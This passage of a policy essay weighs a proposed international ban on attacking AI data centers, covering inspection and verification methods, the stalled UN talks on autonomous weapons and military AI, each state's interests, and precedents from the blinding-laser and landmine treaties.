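A cloud company would be reluctant to show inspectors its customers' data, its contracts or the inner workings of its AI models. Ansari adds that monitoring could conflict with privacy laws, and that governments would resist any system that let a foreign state switch off their chips.

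Governments also fear that inspectors will spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. India's suspicion of inspections limited its 1988 agreement with Pakistan. At a data center, an inspector might learn where the backup power is or how to break into the network, which would help an enemy later attack it.

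The draft superintelligence agreement would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, and rely more on automatic checks there. A non-attack agreement could leave openly military sites off its list of protected sites. It would have more trouble with commercial sites whose owners say they have no military customers but don't want to reveal who their customers are.

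One solution is a check that gives the inspector an answer but not the evidence behind it. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment that could confirm that a closed container held plutonium from a weapon. The equipment was meant to show only a green or red light, so that inspectors would not learn secrets about the weapon's design. They never put it into regular use.

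Inspectors could get similar answers from a data center if the secure area on a chip confirmed that only approved programs had run, or if a jointly controlled facility reran a sample of work and reported whether the hashes matched. Hashes can reveal secrets if each one covers very little text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an inspector could guess a passage shorter than about seven tokens (words or parts of words) by trying the likely combinations, so they recommend hashing longer passages.

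These checks work only for facts that a machine can verify. A machine could confirm that a site had run nothing except 40 approved programs, but it could not reliably determine whether the work was military, because an army may use the same database or language model as a bank. A list of approved programs would suit a health service that runs the same software every day, but not a public cloud whose customers constantly upload new programs.

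For public clouds, a rule about customers would be more practical. The host government could promise that listed sites would not serve armed forces, defense ministries or named military contractors, and a neutral auditor could check the customer records, although some military work would escape notice.

### Nuclear inspection as a model

The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to the commentary on the draft superintelligence agreement. States can evidently accept permanent monitoring of valuable industrial sites.

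Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, compare how much enters and leaves a plant, and test surfaces for traces. Nuclear inspection is a good model for tracking AI chips, which are also physical, scarce and countable, but not for detecting military software, which has no weight and can be deleted.

Before 1991, the IAEA concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same lesson for chips. A government could pass every inspection at its declared data centers while training a prohibited model elsewhere.

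Missile treaties offer a less intrusive model. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile outside certain former missile factories, but they could not enter the factories. The device that Cankaya and colleagues propose would similarly monitor the data leaving a data center. This is harder than checking large trucks for missiles, because a target's position takes up only a few dozen bits.

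Ansari argues that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. This standard is sensible for limits on AI training, which can take months. It is less reassuring in a war, when an army might need a protected data center for only a week and would not care if inspectors discovered the tampering afterwards.

Inspection did not protect Iran's nuclear sites from attack in 2025, so a treaty under which states accepted inspectors would need a separate promise not to attack the inspected sites.

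### The 1972 promise not to interfere with monitoring

The United States and the Soviet Union made a related promise in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses. Under the treaty, each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things in ways that would impede it. Later arms control treaties repeated the promise, and the draft superintelligence agreement copies it.

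The two countries protected these satellites even though photographs that helped count missile silos could also help target them. Each side accepted being watched so that it could watch the other. An agreement on data centers could use the same bargain. States would promise not to attack a declared site while its monitoring equipment was working, and not to hack the equipment or cut off its power.

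States would have less reason to keep such a promise about data centers than they had to leave each other's satellites alone during the Cold War. Destroying a rival's satellites would have left a nuclear power unable to see an attack coming, whereas destroying a data center cuts off information about only that site, which no longer has working chips to monitor. The 1972 model may therefore work better for the shared parts of a monitoring system, such as the servers that check chips' locations, because an attack on them would affect every site.

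The promise also lasted only as long as the treaties that contained it, so a data center agreement would need its own version. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START, a later US–Russian treaty with a similar clause, could not run beyond February 2026.

The ban on concealment would need changes too. Underground and camouflaged data centers, which Russia's digital ministry has proposed, would protect civilian servers but make satellite monitoring harder. The ABM Treaty dealt with a similar problem by allowing each country to continue its existing construction practices. An agreement on data centers could allow underground buildings if the owner declared them and let inspectors in.

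## Why states have resisted binding limits on military AI

Better verification would help only if governments wanted a binding agreement. Since 2014 they have discussed limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but have not agreed on a binding rule. A ban on attacking data centers would be a different kind of promise, but the same governments would have to accept it, and they would probably raise some of the same objections.

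### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

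A government has reasons to block a proposed protocol it dislikes, even though it could decline to join. Once a protocol exists, other states may treat the weapon it restricts as illegitimate, and lawyers may eventually cite the protocol as evidence of customary law.

In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. On September 5, 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

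The parties then met in November for their review conference, held about every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a treaty by 2026. In a video message, he urged delegates to move toward negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

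The UN arms conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. A headline on The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent.

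Delegates instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group will now write a whole agreement, not just its elements. But the parties will still decide by consensus, so the governments that blocked treaty negotiations in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028.

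### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a few opponents cannot stop it from adopting a resolution. Its resolutions on military AI do not bind anyone, but the votes show which governments object:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
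| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, 2024 (committee vote) | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Human Rights Watch reported the first of these totals in January 2024 and the second that December. The committee figures are from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and those for 2025 are from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026, 163 states supported that year's resolution on autonomous weapons in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

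The main change was that the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution on military AI, opposed a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Russia, Israel and the United States, whose forces reportedly struck data centers in 2026, all voted against the further discussions the resolutions proposed. Iran, whose forces reportedly also struck data centers that year, abstained on both military AI and autonomous weapons, and China abstained on autonomous weapons in 2025.

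Most governments could support these resolutions because they required very little of them. The 2025 text on military AI mainly arranged three days of informal talks, and its sponsors told the committee they did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. Another 2025 resolution, which called for human control over the command systems for nuclear weapons, had much less support. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and Britain and France joined the United States, Russia and Israel in opposing it. A resolution against attacking data centers might pass easily if it only expressed concern, but lose votes if it covered the computers that support a country's nuclear forces.

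UN members held informal talks on military AI in Geneva on June 15–17, 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from exchanges of information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The participants mostly agreed that the talks should continue.

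### The voluntary declarations

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will test military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration is not legally binding and does not prohibit any weapon. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

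The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. A similar number supported the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 participating states signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China did not sign.

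Making a text voluntary does not guarantee that major powers will sign it. The A Coruña recommendations covered steps such as assessing risks in more detail, which would not have stopped anyone from using AI in war. A voluntary promise not to attack data centers would be a larger commitment, because a government would have to give up a specific military option. A text modeled on these declarations would probably attract European and Asian countries that have no plans to attack data centers.

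### The reasons governments give

#### Military advantage

Governments expect AI to help them win wars. Explaining its vote in 2024, Russia said autonomous weapons could show "much greater effectiveness than human operators" and make fewer errors (Russian Foreign Ministry, *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). The United States has acted on a similar view. During the air strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, its forces used the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help identify targets.

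If a government thinks AI gives its army an advantage, it must expect the enemy's army to benefit too, which gives it a reason to attack the data centers that run the enemy's AI. As armies depend more on AI, they gain more by destroying each other's compute. A ban on attacks therefore becomes harder to negotiate each year, even if the sites are also becoming more important to civilians.

#### Distrust of rivals

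A government may also fear that its rivals will cheat on an agreement while it complies. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that governments could not verify compliance and that Russia and China would probably not keep their commitments.

This objection is weaker against a non-attack agreement. A state can secretly develop a prohibited weapon for years and gain an advantage that others can't quickly match. But a missile strike on a data center is immediately visible, and the victim can respond by resuming its own attacks. The victim still loses whatever was in the building, so it would still need backups under a treaty.

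Distrust matters much more if protection depends on keeping military work out of the data center, which inspectors would have trouble checking.

#### Unclear definitions

Russia complained that the 2024 resolution used "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and "autonomous weapons systems" inconsistently, and said this could cause legal uncertainty. The second term is broader and could include a drone that destroys only other drones.

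China has used a particularly narrow definition of fully autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed five characteristics, including that humans could not stop the weapon once it had started and that the weapon could learn to exceed their expectations. China said it would support a ban on using such weapons, but few armies would want one that fits that description, and the ban would leave nearly all Chinese military AI unaffected.

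A data center is easier to define than an autonomous weapon because it is a building at a fixed location. Governments could avoid most arguments about which buildings qualify by exchanging lists, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear facilities. They would still have to define "attack" and, if the treaty made an exception for it, "military use". As with autonomous weapons, a government could accept the treaty in principle and then insist on a definition that does not restrict its own conduct. Russia, for example, could agree to spare civilian data centers but classify any site that provides internet access to soldiers as military.

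#### Civilian technology

The same AI often has both military and civilian uses. Russia opposes "artificial prohibitions" on autonomous weapons and the technologies that go into them. The United States objected more broadly in 2025, saying in its *Explanation of vote* that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN "would stifle innovation" and violate national sovereignty.

The American objection is a poor reason to reject a ban on attacks, because a ban would not stop companies from developing any kind of AI. Companies would have more reason to invest in countries exposed to attack if they expected governments to honor the ban. But the objection would have some force if governments barred military customers from protected sites, because cloud companies could lose business.

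#### Existing law

Russia's most general argument is that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and do "not need to be modernized or adapted". It thinks states should concentrate on obeying existing rules. Most governments at the November conference disagreed, because the drafters of those rules did not have automated targeting decisions in mind.

Russia could easily say the same about data centers, and would probably benefit. In September it offered no evidence for its claim that the sites it struck in Kyiv served Ukraine's army, and it has faced no legal penalty. A new agreement could require a government to present evidence and wait for a reply before striking a listed site. Russia would then lose the freedom that makes existing law attractive to it.

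#### The choice of forum

Some governments object to the forum where a rule is negotiated as well as to its content. Russia calls the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which meets in Geneva, the "only optimal" forum for discussing autonomous weapons, and it opposed parallel talks in New York. It says the CCW balances humanitarian concerns with defense interests, but the CCW's consensus rule also gives Russia a veto.

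The Trump administration objects to the UN in general. It says it will "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but that it welcomes discussion of military AI with other countries outside the UN. The United States has already negotiated directly with China on the subject. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

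That agreement was non-binding and required little of either country, since neither was planning to let a machine make the decision. It shows that the two can agree on a narrow point while disagreeing about AI in general. They could discuss sparing data centers in the same way, without accepting that the UN has authority over either country's AI. The CCW would be an awkward place for such talks because its protocols deal with particular weapons, and the missiles used against data centers would usually be the same kinds used against other targets, such as barracks.

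### Which states would gain from a ban on attacks

Very few countries have much AI compute. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The database was incomplete, especially for China, but missing data could not explain such a large gap between these two countries and the rest. A treaty that protected every AI data center equally would mostly protect American data centers.

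Attacking an AI data center can be very cheap. If Iran sent 100 Shahed drones against the first part of Stargate UAE, they would cost $5 million at $50,000 each, which is near the top of the usual estimates. Epoch AI puts the investment there at $7.6 billion, so destroying 1% of it would cause $76 million of damage, about 15 times the cost of the drones. This leaves out the cost of American retaliation, which could be far greater, but Iran may expect to be bombed whether or not it attacks a data center.

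A ban would affect the countries most involved very differently:

| State | What the ban would protect | What the state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The most AI compute, including exposed sites abroad | Strikes on enemy data centers, and the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project |
| China | Less compute, which US export controls make harder to replace | The option of slowing American AI by force |
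| UAE and Bahrain | Foreign-owned cloud sites and, in the UAE, a large AI campus | Very little |
| Russia | Sites within reach of Ukrainian drones | A way to disrupt Ukraine's networks |
| Ukraine | Sites in its cities, though it keeps important records abroad | A way to retaliate against a larger economy |
| Iran | A small number of domestic sites | A threat that it uses to deter American and Israeli attacks |
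| Countries that rent computing abroad | Their data and online services | Very little |

Iran has the least reason to accept a treaty that covers only data centers, much as Pakistan had little reason to accept India's 1994 proposal to spare cities and economic targets. Countries that want such a treaty would therefore have to offer Iran something else. The United States and Israel could agree to spare Iranian power stations, whose loss would hurt Iran more than the loss of its few data centers. A global treaty might offer poorer countries access to AI computing. Similarly, under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Many of those countries have since complained that the nuclear powers did not disarm in return, so they might want access to the computing before they signed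 a new treaty.

Countries that rent computing abroad would be easier to persuade. Bangladesh and the Pacific Islands Forum have already raised the risk to data centers in the UN's cyber talks. Their support would give a treaty more signatures and political weight, but their own data would still be at risk because they are not the likely attackers.

### Why the largest owners of compute might agree

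The unequal distribution of compute is also the best reason for the United States and China to want a ban on attacking data centers. Other countries can hurt them by attacking a single site, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, whose AI chips would be slow to replace. China has less compute to lose than the United States, but each lost chip may matter more because China cannot freely buy the best American ones.

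A ban on attacks would also leave both countries free to build whatever AI they liked, sell it abroad and use it in weapons. The Trump administration's objections to UN control over AI therefore don't apply to a simple promise not to bomb data centers. A president who wanted the United States to win the AI race could present the promise as protection for American companies.

The argument for banning attacks on AI data centers has three weaknesses. First, American leaders may think their territory is already safe enough, because Iran cannot easily reach Tennessee and a Chinese attack there could start a nuclear war. A ban would then most benefit American sites abroad. Second, supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) want to keep the ability to attack a rival's AI data centers. Third, the claim that a ban limits nobody's AI is true only if the ban is unconditional. If listed sites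 had to refuse military work, a treaty would restrict where the Pentagon and China's armed forces could run their models.

The United States would probably accept a conditional ban most readily for commercial sites in the Gulf. The Pentagon already keeps its most sensitive work in the United States or in its own facilities, so it might have little to move out of the commercial sites.

### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

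The parties to the CCW have banned a new weapon before. In October 1995, at the convention's first review conference, they agreed by consensus to Protocol IV, which prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It entered into force in 1998. More than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale.

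A ban on blinding lasers looked unlikely at first. Sweden had proposed the subject in the 1980s, but the United States resisted a ban for years while its army developed a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyesight. China was marketing a portable blinding laser in 1995. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban, and the Pentagon changed its position that September, a few weeks before the conference. The US Army then canceled its rifle-mounted laser.

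The protocol on blinding lasers was easier to accept because it is narrow. It bans only laser weapons designed to blind people, so armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs and disable optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind a soldier by accident. Armies also had other ways to stop enemy soldiers, and few officers had built their plans around blinding them.

Those conditions are mostly missing for data centers. Several armies attacked data centers in 2026, and at least Russia and Ukraine seem to have found the attacks useful. A comparably narrow rule might still be possible. For example, states could ban deliberate attacks on data centers that serve only hospitals and leave all other sites to existing law. No army would lose much by agreeing, since attacks on medical services are already illegal and the rule would only add a list of the buildings.

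### The landmine treaty

States have also made a treaty by leaving a forum where a few governments could block it. In May 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban antipersonnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban.

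Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines negotiated a treaty outside the UN, and at their final conference, in Oslo, a two-thirds vote was enough for a decision. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the mines that protect South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran also stayed out. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

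The treaty still accomplished a great deal. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. Even some governments outside it have restricted their use of mines.

A treaty that key states refuse to join would work less well for data centers than for landmines. A country that gives up landmines makes its own farmers and children safer even if its neighbors don't join, but a promise not to bomb data centers does little to make anyone safer when it comes from a country that never meant to bomb one. A treaty without the United States, Israel, Russia and Iran would leave out one side in the war over Ukraine and every government with an important role in the Gulf strikes except the host countries.

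A group of willing states could still agree on a useful treaty, though it would mainly cover precautions at their own data centers. They could keep military work away from hospital systems, require backups abroad and publish a standard list of protected sites. Those measures would reduce the harm from an attack by a country outside the group and make the attack harder to justify.

The landmine treaty has also lost members since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland thought they might need mines to defend themselves and have withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia, which isn't bound by the treaty. They left despite the treaty's broad support. In the December 2025 General Assembly vote on it, 159 states voted in favor, only Russia voted against and 19 abstained.

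Their withdrawals took effect after six months because the countries were at peace. Under Article 20, a country at war when its six months' notice ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for. A treaty on data centers would need a similar rule against leaving during a war, when a government would most want to leave. It would also have to state that suspension is not allowed.
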